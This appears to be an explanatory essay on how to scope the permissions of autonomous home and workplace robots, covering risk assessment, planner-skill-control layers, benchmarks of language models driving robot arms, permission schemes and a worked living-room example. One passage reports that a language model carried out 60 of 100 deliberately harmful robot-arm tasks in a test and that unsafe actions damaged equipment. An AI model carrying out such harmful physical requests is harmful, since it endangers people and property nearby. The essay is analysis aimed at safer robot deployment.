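# How Much Freedom to Move and Act Should Autonomous Robots Have in Homes and Workplaces?

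## Task-specific and general-purpose robots, and how far each can be predicted

An autonomous robot senses its surroundings and moves through them, or changes them, without a person steering each movement. Tens of millions work on private premises, meaning homes and workplaces where an owner, occupier or employer controls who comes in. Nearly all do one job. Robots in a newer and far smaller group have arms and take spoken or written instructions, so their owners can ask for tasks the manufacturer didn't anticipate.

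A task-specific robot does one job or a short fixed list of jobs. A general-purpose robot attempts many tasks, including ones its maker did not list. How much freedom either should have depends heavily on how well people can predict what it will do.

### The machines in use now

Robot vacuums and mowers are the familiar task-specific robots of the home. In workplaces, task-specific robots carry pallets across warehouses, scrub supermarket floors, or take linen, meals and medicines along hospital corridors. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's association, put 2025 sales of consumer robots at almost 34.2 million (Notimérica, *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%*, 2026). Suppliers sold almost 250,000 professional service robots that year, including 117,500 for transport and logistics. According to Rachman, Lemon and Brady's *What “Safe Robot” Means*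 (2026), factories run around 5 million more single-purpose machines, such as arms that spray-paint cars.

Robots for domestic tasks such as cleaning made up 97% of consumer robot sales in 2024, and there were 536 registered sales of robots for care at home, according to IFR's *Executive Summary WR 2025 Service Robots* (2025). The IFR's numbers come from a sample of suppliers (238 in the latest edition), and it warns against comparing editions. For example, the older edition reported sales of 20.1 million consumer robots for 2024, while the 37% growth reported in the newer one implies about 25 million for the same year.

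Counts of humanoids, meaning robots with a head, arms and usually two legs, differ far more. Chinese industry bodies claim more robots from China alone than either of two research firms, Smart Analytics Global and Counterpoint Research, counts worldwide. WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) gives Smart Analytics Global's figures. The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026) gives Counterpoint's, and IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026) gives its third-quarter figures. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) pointed out the discrepancy for one alliance, and Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) relayed a still higher claim from another body.

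| Period | What the figure covers | Humanoids | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | World | about 2,500 | count | Rachman and colleagues |
| 2025 | World, taller than 140 cm, IFR sample | about 7,000 | count | Notimérica |
| Jan–Jun 2026 | World | about 19,100 | count | WAM |
| Jan–Jun 2026 | World | over 22,000 | count | The Standard |
| Jan–Jun 2026 | Chinese vendors | over 30,000 | industry claim | ChinaTechNews |
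| Jan–Jun 2026 | China | over 40,000 | industry claim | Tao and Zhang |
| Jan–Sep 2026 | World | over 38,000 | count | IT之家 |
| All of 2026 | World | over 50,000 | projection | The Standard |
| All of 2026 | World | about 60,000 | projection | WAM |
| All of 2026 | World | about 82,000 | projection | Rachman and colleagues |
| 2030 | World | 500,000 | projection | WAM |

Some of the disagreement is probably about what counts as a humanoid, since a count that includes small, cheap models will be higher than the IFR's. But the two research firms differ even on how many robots Agibot, the largest maker, shipped in the half-year, with one counting 8,400 and the other around 9,700. By Counterpoint's numbers, shipments would reach 82,000 in 2026 only if the last quarter exceeded the first three combined. The projection of 50,000 looks much easier to reach.

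Few of these machines are in homes so far. According to Global Times' *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*, the Chinese company PrimeBOT claimed in November 2026 to have built 10,000 "personal robots", priced from about $3,000, and had begun delivering the first ones to buyers on 1 October. That figure doesn't show how many of the robots do anything useful in a home. The IFR judges that most humanoid applications remain specialised and often need teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot from a distance.

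### Why a fixed job makes a robot predictable

Before selling a machine, a maker normally works through a procedure that engineers call risk assessment. Each step uses the result of the one before. For a robot vacuum it goes roughly like this:

1. The maker states the intended use: picking up dry dirt from indoor floors, on one storey, in a home. It adds the misuse that anyone could foresee. A toddler will sit on the robot. Somebody will run it across a wet bathroom, or leave it going beside an open staircase.
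2. It lists the hazards that follow. The robot can drive off a stair and land on someone. The brush can catch hair or fingers, the battery can overheat, a person can trip over the thing in the dark, and a trailing cable can bring down a lamp. The list is short because the machine has little more than two driven wheels, a brush and a fan, all within a hand's breadth of the floor.
3. It estimates how bad each injury would be and how likely. Mass and speed settle much of this. A vacuum of 4 kg moving at 0.3 metres per second carries ½mv² = 0.18 joules, about what a small apple gains in a fall of 18 cm.
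4. It reduces each risk, by changing the design where it can, by adding a safeguard where it can't, and by warning the user about whatever is left. Low weight belongs to the design. The safeguards include downward-facing sensors that stop the wheels at an edge and a cut-off for a jammed brush motor. The manual tells the owner to pick up cables.
5. It tests the result. Engineers drive the robot at stair edges over pale floors and dark ones, with clean sensors and dusty ones, and go back to step 4 if it falls.

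We still can't predict which way the vacuum will turn at the sofa, and its route may differ every day. But the procedure limits what the robot can do, and for safety that limit is more useful than a forecast of each movement, because every possible route consists of wheels and a brush going over a floor. The controller helps too, because its software contains a rule that stops the wheels when the floor sensor's reading drops below a threshold. An engineer can read that rule and test the robot on both sides of the threshold.

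The procedure still works for other task-specific robots, though it is harder to apply. A warehouse transporter is heavy enough to crush a foot, but the employer can mark lanes and train the staff. A hospital delivery robot shares its corridor with untrained patients and visitors. Its job is still to carry a closed cabinet from one door to another, so the maker can list the hazards.

### Where the procedure stops working

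For a general-purpose robot, even step 1 is difficult, because the intended use is whatever somebody asks for. Suppose a home has 200 movable objects and 50 places to put them. "Put this there" covers 10,000 instructions, and two such instructions in a row give 100 million combinations. Most are harmless, but the maker can't exclude the harmful ones as a group. Whether a combination is harmful depends on which objects and places are involved and who is nearby, and the maker has seen neither the objects nor the rooms.

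A kitchen knife, like a general-purpose robot, has open-ended uses, but nobody asks its maker to list them because the person holding it judges each cut. When a robot works alone, nobody is there to judge each action, so the judgement has to come from the machine or from limits that someone set beforehand.

Arms make this worse. A robot vacuum shares a house with the bleach, the hob, the kettle, the medicines and the upstairs windows, but it can't reach any of them. An arm that can open a cupboard can reach everything inside, and an arm strong enough to lift a full pan can do harm with it. Step 4 can't remove these risks without a loss, because taking away the arm's reach or strength also takes away its usefulness. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the accidents that can result. A humanoid whose motors and sensors are all working correctly sets a full glass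 of milk on a tilted table, because its reasoning doesn't identify the combination as a hazard.

If a robot's controller is a neural network trained on examples, it contains no rule about milk or tables that an engineer could look up. Testers can only try cases, and the results may not hold for cases they didn't try. Perlo and colleagues argue that high autonomy and continuous learning strain existing methods of safety testing. If a robot keeps learning after a test, its test results may no longer describe how it behaves.

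Roboticists have tools for proving things about a robot's motion, and Perlo and colleagues name several that go back years. Given an accurate model of the robot and its surroundings, such a proof can show that an arm will stay out of a marked zone, whatever software chose the movement. But the property to be proved must be stated in coordinates, speeds or forces, and "do not put anything poisonous where a child will drink it" can't be stated that way. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most of them also focused on physical safety, and that standards lagged behind the technology.

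### Planner, skills and body control

Some layers of the machine's software are much more predictable than others, so calling the whole machine unpredictable is too coarse. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (Grid Robotics, 2026) describes three such layers.

The top layer is the planner, a model that handles language and images. It splits the user's request into steps, picks a skill for each step and checks whether the step worked. The skills, in the layer below, carry out single steps such as grasping an object or crossing a room. Many are vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. The bottom layer, body control, keeps the robot balanced and drives each joint to its target. Body control runs roughly 50 to 1,000 times a second and commercial skill models run 5 to 200 times a second, but a frontier language model used as the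 planner may take several seconds to tens of seconds to make one decision.

Grid Robotics uses the example request "find the red cup and bring it to the dining table". The planner turns it into four steps: locate, grasp, carry and place. It calls a perception routine to find the cup, then a grasping skill that streams targets to body control. The grasping skill could report success while the wrist camera shows the cup still on the shelf. If the planner relies on the report alone, the robot will go to the table without the cup. A good planner checks the report against the camera image and tries the grasp again from another side.

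Body control is the easiest layer to predict because its job is narrow and it enforces the body's limits at every control step, though makers of humanoids increasingly use trained networks here too. Skills are harder to predict. A grasping network that works on the cups in its training data may fail on an unfamiliar cup or in different light, and nobody can tell in advance where it will fail. Some designs also obscure what passes between layers. In Helix, a system from the company Figure AI, the upper model sends the lower one a string of numbers with no readable meaning, so an observer can't see which action the upper model selected. Most of the open-endedness comes from the planner, which turns a sentence into a series of physical acts, possibly one that no robot has carried out before.

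Slow planning also makes a robot harder to predict, because a child can walk into the kitchen during the 15 or 20 seconds a planner spends on one decision. Grid Robotics therefore puts a separate event monitor beside the three layers. It watches for people, collisions and interruptions, and follows predefined rules to slow or stop the robot without waiting for the planner. This makes the robot a little easier to predict, as a robot vacuum is, at least where the monitor's detectors are simple rules.

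The layers can come from different makers. In July 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics ER 2, a planner for tasks lasting several minutes. It was released alongside vision-language-action models, one of which can adapt to an entirely new robot body with a few hours of data (Google DeepMind, 2026). The planner can pass movement to any vision-language-action model and can call web search or any function a developer defines, according to Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*. A firm may therefore have assessed an arm's hazards without ever seeing the planner that ends up controlling it.

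### Frontier language models at the controls

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose language model, and within weeks several groups had connected it to robots without retraining it for the purpose. Some used it to plan tasks that the robot carried out with learned skills, while others had it choose the robot's movements directly.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, ran the largest comparison of the direct kind. They used RoboDojo, a simulated test with 42 tasks for robot arms. At each turn the model received three camera views and the robot's state, and answered with a target position for one or both grippers. Ordinary software without any learning worked out the joint movements and rejected impossible targets, though it did not guarantee freedom from collisions. Astra succeeded in 22.48% of 2,100 trials, ahead of all 40 trained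 robot models on the public leaderboard. (It also received a written description of each task and its scoring stages, which the trained models had not had.)

That average combines very uneven results. Astra arranged blocks into the largest possible number in 60% of trials, compared with 4.7% for the best trained model, and solved equations in 40%, where every trained model scored zero. But it built a tower in only 2% of trials, compared with 78.7% for the best trained model, and in one recorded failure it knocked over the existing blocks while reaching for the next. It poured liquid into a cup in 4%. People judge a helper's competence at new tasks by what they have already seen it do, which is misleading with this robot. An owner who watched it solve an equation would reasonably expect it to be able to pour a glass of water, but it would nearly always fail.

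The same experiment shows how little a robot's hardware determines what it can do. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, succeeded in 0.88% of trials with the same interface and simulated arms. Changing the model, which for the owner could be an overnight update, therefore multiplied the success rate by about 25. A hazard list written for the old version would describe a robot that could barely pick anything up.

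Results also vary between test suites. *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026) reports that Astra succeeded in 737 of 800 simulated episodes, or 92.1%, on a set of tasks that require remembering earlier events. People had scored 90.5%, with a different interface. But each decision took an average of 18.3 seconds while the simulator was paused, as Grid Robotics notes. A person walking at an ordinary pace covers about 25 metres in that time.

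Putting learned skills back under the language model's control helps on some tasks. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026) reports that Astra, combined with a trained action model, reached 48% on a subset of RoboDojo and 38.7% on tasks that involve both moving around and handling objects. Astra reached 92% on following route instructions. The team concludes that useful task decisions have advanced further than reliable physical control. This makes failures hard to predict, because the plan will often look sensible until the robot's hand slips.

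Most of these trials took place in simulation, where there is no physical equipment to damage. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports that when Zhang and colleagues moved to real arms, unsafe actions damaged equipment and they had to halt trials. The same review reports that in the RoboHarm test, Astra completed 60 of 100 deliberately harmful robot-arm tasks and refused two. Foreseeable misuse of the vacuum meant a toddler riding on it, but here it includes anything harmful that a person might type.

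### Surprising vacuums and confined humanoids

Simple robots are less predictable than the contrast so far suggests. A robot vacuum that runs over a dog's mess can spread it through every room on its map. Its downward-facing sensor can register a black rug as a drop, so the robot stops at the edge as it would at a staircase. In both cases the robot moves and brushes as usual, and the unexpected result comes from what is in the room. Simple robots can also create privacy risks, which a hazard list that covers only injuries omits. Perlo and colleagues point out that a robot that moves around with cameras and microphones collects more information than any fixed device.

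A predictable robot can still cause harm. Perlo and colleagues cite several reports that industrial injuries rose after firms brought in AI-controlled robots. These reports alone don't show that the robots caused the increase, but they are a reason not to assume that a task is safe because it is known.

Still, the procedure can handle these surprises. Once a maker knows about the dog, it adds an item to the list and changes the sensor or the software. The correction applies to every unit because they all do the same job. After some years the list stops growing much. There is no comparable reason to expect the list to stop growing for a robot that follows open instructions, because an owner may ask for something new next week.

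General-purpose robots can be given specific tasks, and at present they mostly are. IT之家's report on Counterpoint's third-quarter figures describes the jobs. Agibot's robots guide visitors around the Chimelong theme parks and load and unload parts at factory stations. Galbot's robots work in pharmacies, in a project with the delivery company Meituan that has moved from trial to daily operation. If a robot fetches boxes from known shelves and takes them to a known counter, someone can list the use, the objects and the hazards and test them one by one, as with a task-specific robot.

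Confining a robot in this way leaves some uncertainty. The robot still relies on a learned grasping skill and will sometimes drop a box. Counterpoint says that shops, with their changing stock and round-the-clock hours, expose weaknesses that laboratory tests miss. Rachman and colleagues calculate that a robot that gets 99% of its movements right will make 100 mistakes a day if it makes 10,000 movements. A two-legged robot can also fall over, whatever its instructions. The arms can still physically do everything they could do before, so the confinement is only as reliable as whatever enforces it. Instructing the planner to stay with the boxes is a weak barrier because the planner is the layer that is hardest to predict. For this reason, Grid Robotics wants permissions and hard limits on force and speed to be enforced in a layer below the language model.

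You can't judge how predictable a robot is without knowing its permitted scope: the places, tasks, objects, kinds of contact, times and supervision conditions under which it may act. A humanoid that only moves boxes between two shelves behind a counter is almost as predictable as a warehouse transporter. If the same humanoid were allowed to do whatever anyone told it to in a family kitchen, its maker could not finish the second step of the assessment.

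## How to write down what a robot may do

Somebody has to write down a robot's permitted scope in enough detail for the robot to follow it and for a person to check it.

### Capability is not permission

Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, treat capability as a property of the machine, and permission as a relation between the machine and a particular place, its people and its supervision. When a maker shows its robot delivering a meal tray, people tend to conclude that the robot should deliver trays in their hospital, which Eide and Holt call a category error. In their example, a care-home resident tells a robot, "Give me my insulin." Even if the robot can fetch the insulin, it should decline, call a nurse and record the request, because nobody has authorised it to give medicine.

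The same distinction applies to software agents. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) points out that a language model told to act as a research analyst can still draft an order and request its execution. The role description influences what the model proposes, but it doesn't set an enforceable limit. Ordinary robot tests tend to treat every available action as legitimate. *EmbodiedGovBench* (2026) therefore proposes counting how often a robot uses an ability it isn't permitted to use at that moment, such as opening a restricted door.

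Eide and Holt also claim that a robot's permissions change from site to site while its capability stays the same, but the claim about capability is too strong. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* reports a simulated study of eight vision-language-action models in which researchers changed only hardware and setup, such as camera mounting, calibration and gripper pads. At the most severe setting, success fell from 93.2% to 50.9%. A robot that can fold towels in a showroom may not be able to do so in a flat, which is another reason to tie permission to a place.

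Moe and Andrews, in *Make Room for Robots* (Issues in Science and Technology), suggest that indoor robots may not need new laws. They note that product-safety rules and liability law already cover domestic robots, and that automated heating and lighting spread through American buildings for decades without new laws. The comparison seems right for a robot vacuum. It is less convincing for a robot with arms, which isn't limited to a short, fixed list of actions as a heating system is. A written scope doesn't require a new law anyway, since an owner could fill one in on a phone.

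### The parts of a scope

The written scope should specify where the robot may go, because location determines which hazards it can meet. Without these limits, a robot sent to find a towel may walk in on someone in the bath. 1X's home humanoid, NEO, has "no go" zones for this purpose, according to The Robot Report. For a robot with arms, the scope should also include height limits, since an owner may want it to reach the worktop but not the shelf above the hob.

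Time covers when a permission starts and when it ends. Without an end time, permission given for one afternoon stays in force after everyone has forgotten giving it. But a permission that simply lapses at six o'clock could leave a robot stopped in the hall, holding a tray of glasses. Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, point out that a robot that abandons a task while holding a full container must still put the container down safely.

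The task line specifies the result the robot should achieve and the steps it may take. Without it, a robot that may enter the kitchen and handle pans could start cooking. Even simple robots come with such a line. In *What liquids should I avoid with this appliance?*, the manufacturer Narwal restricts its robot vacuum to household cleaning between 0 and 35°C and tells owners not to use it on pet waste.

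Objects need their own line, because the same movement can be harmless with one object and dangerous with another. An object's condition matters as much as its kind. Tsai and colleagues note that a full cup needs different handling near electronics than an empty one does. They also imagine a robot that wipes up paint with a dark cloth and is interrupted while rinsing it. If the robot later uses that cloth on a pale chair, it may spread the paint, even though "cloth" was on its list of permitted objects.

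The line on contact with people can range from none, to handing something over, to holding someone up. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) give an example in *ECM Contracts* of what happens when this line is missing. A robot assembled from separate software modules fetches a medical instrument for a clinician. The handover module needs permission to work within 0.5 metres of a person, but the robot only has permission to move along corridors, so a safety gate blocks the handover. They propose comparing each module's needs with its permissions before the robot runs. They tested this kind of checking on documented robot bugs, but none of those bugs involved permissions, so they describe that part as forward-looking.

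Limits on force and speed reduce the harm from a mistake in any of the other parts. Without them, a robot could do a permitted task with permitted objects and still knock somebody over. But one fixed limit may not be enough. Tsai and colleagues cite a test in which a robot arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds, but tilted the water by 22.3 degrees and spilled it. When the controller accounted for the liquid's movement, the arm took 0.87 seconds to stop and tilted the water by only 5.3 degrees. A robot carrying hot tea therefore has to begin slowing down earlier than one carrying a cushion.

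Supervision covers who watches the robot, who answers its questions, and what it does if nobody answers. If the scope leaves out the last of these, the robot may treat silence as consent. The scope should also cover remote helpers. NEO's owners can book a 1X employee to guide the robot through a chore it doesn't know, which puts another person in control of its arms. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends giving anyone who receives a delegated task no more permission than the original person intended to give. Under that rule, an employee booked to fold laundry couldn't use the robot to look through the desk.

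A scope can go out of date if the robot keeps learning, so it should include a line on whether the robot may learn on site or from other homes. According to eWeek's *1X NEO Humanoid Robot Offers Home Chore Help*, 1X uses data from customers' homes to refine its robots' base software.

### The operational design domain

Engineers of automated cars faced part of this problem earlier. They specify an operational design domain, which is the set of conditions for which they designed and tested an automated system. The definition in SAE J3016, the standard that sorts driving automation into levels 0 to 5, includes environment, geography, time of day and road features. For example, a car might drive itself only on motorways, in daylight and dry weather. According to *Setting AI in context* (2022), nobody can guarantee the system's behaviour to any level of safety when it is outside its domain. A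 level 5 system has an unlimited domain by definition.

A related standard, ISO 34503, provides a format for writing such domains. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) notes that the standard also defines a target operational domain, meaning the conditions the vehicle will meet where it is used. Comparing the two domains would be useful for home robots. Suppose a maker has tested its robot on level floors with at least 100 lux of light, and a family has a dim hall with a step down to the kitchen. The comparison would show that the hall has to stay off the robot's map until someone fits a brighter lamp and a ramp.

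Written limits on what a robot may do work only if they are precise. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, blames ambiguous terms in earlier definitions for many misunderstandings. For example, "a well-lit room" is ambiguous, so a better limit would be a light level the robot can measure, such as 100 lux.

Engineers have applied the idea beyond roads. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) adapts it to farm machines, and a version for ships includes the human operators' abilities and the available fallbacks. A version for homes needs to include these too, since a robot that is safe with an adult in the next room may not be safe alone.

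But an operational design domain isn't enough to specify what a robot may do. A car's only task is driving, so its engineers need to list only the conditions it can drive in. A general-purpose robot does many tasks, so its engineers must list those too. The domain also leaves out what the household wants. A family may want to keep a robot out of a teenager's bedroom even if the robot would work flawlessly there.

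Let *K* be the set of all actions the robot can perform, *D* the set of actions and conditions its maker has tested, and *P* the set of actions and conditions allowed by someone with the authority to do so. The robot may act only within the overlap of *D* and *P*, which is usually much smaller than *K*.

### Autonomy scales and the size of a job

An autonomy level measures how much of the sensing, deciding and acting a robot does without a person. In 1978, Sheridan and Verplank drew up a ten-step scale from a machine that does only what its operator requires to one that makes all the decisions (summarised in *Ethics of Autonomous Collective Decision-Making*). Small steps on such a scale can matter a great deal. On the ten-point scale in *Human–Robot Interaction in Agriculture*, a robot at level 4 suggests an action and the person remains free to choose another, while a robot at level 6 allows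 a limited time for a veto and then goes ahead. Suppose a robot wants to throw out a pile of old letters while their owner is in the shower. At level 4 it would leave the letters where they are, but at level 6 it would throw them out if the owner missed the chance to veto.

The usual starting point for robots that work around people is the scale in *Toward a Framework for Levels of Robot Autonomy* (Beer, Fisk and Rogers, 2014). It considers separately who senses, who plans and who acts, and ranks the combinations from manual control to full autonomy. Researchers still define robot autonomy in similar terms. *Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots*, for instance, defines it as the extent to which a robot carries out its own operations "without external control".

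However, a single number describes a permission poorly, because it can hide who sets the goals, who approves risky actions and who remains accountable. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* recommends that hospitals report these separately from what the robot can do. Huang (2004) had already described a metric with separate axes for task difficulty, the difficulty of the surroundings and interaction with people.

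Many scales also grade the robot, even though the level depends on its software and how people use it. In a warehouse example from *An Overview of Robotic Grippers* (2023), a robot that fetches items when a person asks is at level 2. The same robot reaches level 3 once it may start tasks in an order it chooses. *A Survey* (2025), by contrast, gives its top grade to a robot with full autonomy and advanced social intelligence. That grade might help a parent choose between robots, but not decide whether to let one into the nursery.

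FAI's *The Two Axes of Robot Classification* (2026) draws the most useful distinction for writing a scope. In a low-autonomy control system, people have specified all the possible sequences of actions in advance and the software selects among them, so the list of permitted actions already exists in the software. A high-autonomy system generates its own sequence. For example, a robot told to load the dishwasher works out which items to pick up and where to put them. Somebody still has to write the list of permitted actions for this kind of system.

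*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* adds a ladder for the size of the job. It has four levels, each of which includes the ones below:

- A *primitive* is one local skill, such as picking up a cup.
- A *task* combines skills, such as making and serving coffee.
- A *workflow* combines tasks that depend on one another, such as preparing breakfast for four.
- A *role* is a lasting responsibility, such as managing breakfast every day around the household's schedules.

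Current robots can do primitives and some tasks in homes they haven't seen before. One company, Sunday Robotics, reports 99.1% success at folding laundry in such homes. So far, workflows have only been shown in demonstrations by single companies, and according to the roadmap, no known robot has held a role in an unstructured environment without human repair. The ladder measures what a robot can be trusted to complete, but like the other scales, it doesn't measure whether anyone wants the robot to do the job. It is still useful for writing a scope, because the step from workflow to role is easy to overlook in ordinary speech. For example, "take care of breakfast" sounds like "get breakfast", but it is an ongoing responsibility rather than a job that ends when people have eaten.

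### Levels of Earned Autonomy

Eide and Holt's own proposal, Levels of Earned Autonomy, grades grants rather than robots. A grant covers one identified robot doing one kind of task at one site, so the same robot can hold several grants with different levels.

Wybe Labs, a company, released the proposal as a draft, open for comment until 30 November 2026. The paper describing it is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and it states that the scheme is neither an adopted standard nor a legally recognised way to authorise robots.

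Each grant has an autonomy level from A0 to A5. At A0 a person operates the robot remotely. A1 is assisted execution, A2 supervised task autonomy, A3 conditional autonomy and A4 limited high autonomy. A5 would be open autonomy, with no supervision and no set limits. The draft offers no way to qualify for A5, deliberately, because Eide and Holt think the evidence can't yet support it. The kind of contact and the way the robot learns then cap the level:

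| Class | Meaning | Highest autonomy level |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | No contact with people | no cap |
| C1 | Being near people and interacting with them | no cap |
| C2 | Physical assistance | A2, with live supervision |
| C3 | Clinical actions on the body | A1 |
| LM0 | Frozen software | A4 |
| LM1 | Updates only after a check | A4 |
| LM2 | Learning on site | A3 |
| LM3 | Learning across a fleet | A2, unless each site controls its updates |

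Environments fall into three classes: controlled industrial sites (E0), certified institutions (E1) and private households (E2). Evidence from a lower class doesn't count in a higher one, so a spotless record in care homes can't justify granting a robot permissions in a private household. The class itself doesn't cap what a robot may do.

Finally, each grant has a status. It starts as provisional and becomes earned after enough supervised work with few interventions. If the robot's results later fall short, the grant is automatically suspended and drops one autonomy level. A minor injury or near miss also suspends the grant. An injury that needs treatment, or any harm to a vulnerable person, revokes it.

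Eide and Holt give the example of a robot on meal rounds in a care home, with the record "A2/C1/E1/LM1 PROVISIONAL". This means that the robot may carry out the rounds under supervision, may be near residents but not physically assist them, works in an institution, and may have its software changed only through checked releases. The operator hopes to reach A3 later.

If more than one cap applies, the lowest presumably governs. A robot that helps someone out of a chair is limited to A2 even if its maker has completely frozen its software. NEO would probably count as LM3 because data from many homes shape its shared software. It too would then be limited to A2, unless each household controlled its own updates. Under that limit, an owner who schedules chores for when the house is empty would need someone else to supervise the robot.

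The scheme's strength is that its short code forces people to answer questions that a demonstration leaves open. Its caps have less support. Eide and Holt cite only a 2022 study by Saplacan and Tørresen, on how older people perceive social robots, for the limits on C2 and C3 and for the rule that institutional evidence doesn't carry over to homes. Such a study can show what people will accept but not how often a robot at A3 would drop someone, so the caps are better read as cautious starting values.

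The code also leaves out much of the scope, including hours, objects, force and speed, so two robots with the same code could have very different permissions. For example, "A2/C1/E2/LM0" doesn't specify whether a robot whose task is "tidying" may move a burning candle.

### Listing what is allowed or what is forbidden

A scope can list what the robot may do and forbid everything else, or list what it may not do and allow everything else. The home with 200 movable objects and 50 places to put them illustrates the drawbacks of each approach. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 possible instructions are dangerous.

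A careful family writes a list of forbidden instructions and catches 90 of the dangerous ones. The robot remains useful, since it still accepts all 9,900 harmless instructions, but it also accepts ten dangerous ones, and the family doesn't know which. If they instead list 2,000 instructions that they know to be safe, none of the dangerous ones get through. But the robot now refuses 7,900 harmless requests. (In practice this is less bad than it sounds, because people ask for the same few hundred things again and again.)

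The robot could ask about anything that isn't on the list, but an owner who gets twenty questions in an afternoon will probably start saying yes without reading them.

Nobody would write 2,000 lines, so the entries have to be broader. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) proposes listing skills as packages. A package for clearing a table would contain its name and interface, the conditions for starting (for example, nothing on the table is lit), the expected result, the permissions it needs, its risk level, a way to undo it, and the environments where it may run. People could then allow "clear the table" once, with its conditions attached. This works only if the robot acts through declared skills. There is no package to check when a language model chooses the gripper's positions directly, as GPT-6 Astra did in RoboDojo.

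For a robot meant to be useful, the best compromise is probably to allow whole classes of tasks and objects, forbid particular things within those classes, and have the robot ask about everything else. The prohibitions would still cover only hazards that somebody thought of, but they would be exceptions to a short list of allowed classes instead of to everything the robot can do.

### Getting the living room ready for guests

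Suppose an owner tells a home robot to "get the living room ready for guests". *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends turning such a request into a written policy that a person can review. The robot's planner could draft the policy and show it to the owner before starting. But the planner shouldn't be allowed to loosen the household's standing rules, because it is the least predictable part of the robot and would then be setting its own limits. Tsai and colleagues therefore want the task and the protections kept apart, with a separate check on who may change the protections.

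The table shows a possible scope next to one for a warehouse transporter. The numbers are illustrative, and a real scope would need values from tests.

| Part | Home robot | Warehouse transporter |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Living room, hall and kitchen worktop | Marked lanes from the loading bay to the racks |
| Time | Today, 16:00 to 18:00, or until the first guest arrives; put down any load before stopping | 06:00 to 22:00 on working days |
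| Task | Pick up toys, clear and wipe the table, straighten cushions and blankets, vacuum, set out eight glasses; throw nothing away | Move pallets ordered by the stock system |
| Objects | Toys, books, cushions, blankets, crockery; nothing locked, lit, hot or sharp, and no medicines | Labelled, undamaged pallets up to 800 kg |
| Contact | May speak to people; no touching | None |
| Force and speed | Carry up to 1 kg at up to 0.3 m/s; slower with liquids | Up to 1.5 m/s empty and 1 m/s loaded |
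| Supervision | One adult in the house; no answer means leave it alone | Shift supervisor on site |
| Learning | None | Checked updates only |

In Eide and Holt's code, the home scope would be A2/C1/E2/LM0. On the ladder of job sizes it is a workflow, because the robot has to clear the table before it sets out the glasses. That puts it at the edge of what companies have demonstrated. If the owner had said "keep the living room ready for guests", the same chores would have been a role, and the line for time would have had no end date.

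Suppose the good napkins are in a locked drawer with the key beside it. The napkins would help the robot get the room ready, and it can turn a key, but its scope excludes anything locked, so it leaves the drawer alone and tells the owner about the napkins. If the owner had only listed what was forbidden, they would have had to think of that drawer beforehand. A guest who arrives early may tell the robot to open it. Tsai and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a guest asks a robot to enter a room the homeowner has closed. They treat the request as a proposed task, which doesn't change the rule.

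The candle on the table is a harder case. It is unlit when the robot starts, and the scope doesn't list candles among the permitted objects, so the robot should ask before moving it. Then the owner lights it and leaves the room. "Nothing lit" now clearly applies, and the robot must not touch the candle. But it may still wipe the table, and if it pulls the tablecloth it can tip the candle over without touching it. Tsai and colleagues give a similar example, in which a robot moves a lamp whose cord is caught around a glass pitcher. The rule has to be about the outcome and forbid anything that could move a burning object, directly or through something else. The robot should leave the table unwiped and report that.

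Even a well-written rule about flames works only if the robot notices the flame. Tsai and colleagues cite 30 trials of a four-legged robot that inferred its own safety boundaries from camera images. The remaining failures happened because the robot misread the situation or put the boundary in the wrong place. None happened because it failed to enforce a correct boundary.

A child has fallen asleep on the sofa under a blanket. This time the problem is the task list, which tells the robot to straighten blankets. The ban on touching people must override that task, so the scope needs to say that limits on contact take priority over tasks. The robot may also fail to see the child. Tsai and colleagues suggest treating unresolved facts as unknown instead of safe, which here means not lifting or pressing on a blanket unless the robot can tell what is underneath. If it does recognise the child, it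 still has permission to vacuum, and nothing in the table covers noise. A sensible owner would add a rule about noise after the vacuuming first disturbed the child.

Then a curtain catches fire. The scope lists no action for a fire, so a robot following it literally would go on arranging glasses. Eide and Holt's scheme includes a fixed sequence for anything unexpected: secure held objects, announce what is happening, withdraw to a safe position, notify the responsible person, and wait. That is much better than carrying on, but the order is wrong for a fire. The robot should send a warning at once, while it is still putting the glasses down. Its "safe position" must also be clear of the doorway everyone has to leave through.

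In a fire, a person would ignore every house rule to carry out a sleeping child. Under the scheme, lifting a child is physical assistance and requires live supervision, so a robot on its own could not have permission to do it. But if an emergency removed all the limits, anyone could remove them by shouting "fire", and a robot that mistook a candle for a fire would remove them itself. It seems safer for an emergency to add a few named actions, such as sounding an alarm, calling for help and opening the front door, while the limits on contact and force remain. This means that in some fire, a robot strong enough to save a child might not try. That will become harder to defend as robots get better at lifting people.

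Fires are easier to plan for in the warehouse. The employer can connect the building's fire alarm to the transporters, so that one signal sends them all to a bay away from the exits, and can train staff to expect this. The transporters then don't have to recognise a fire or decide whom to help.

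## Who gives permission in a home

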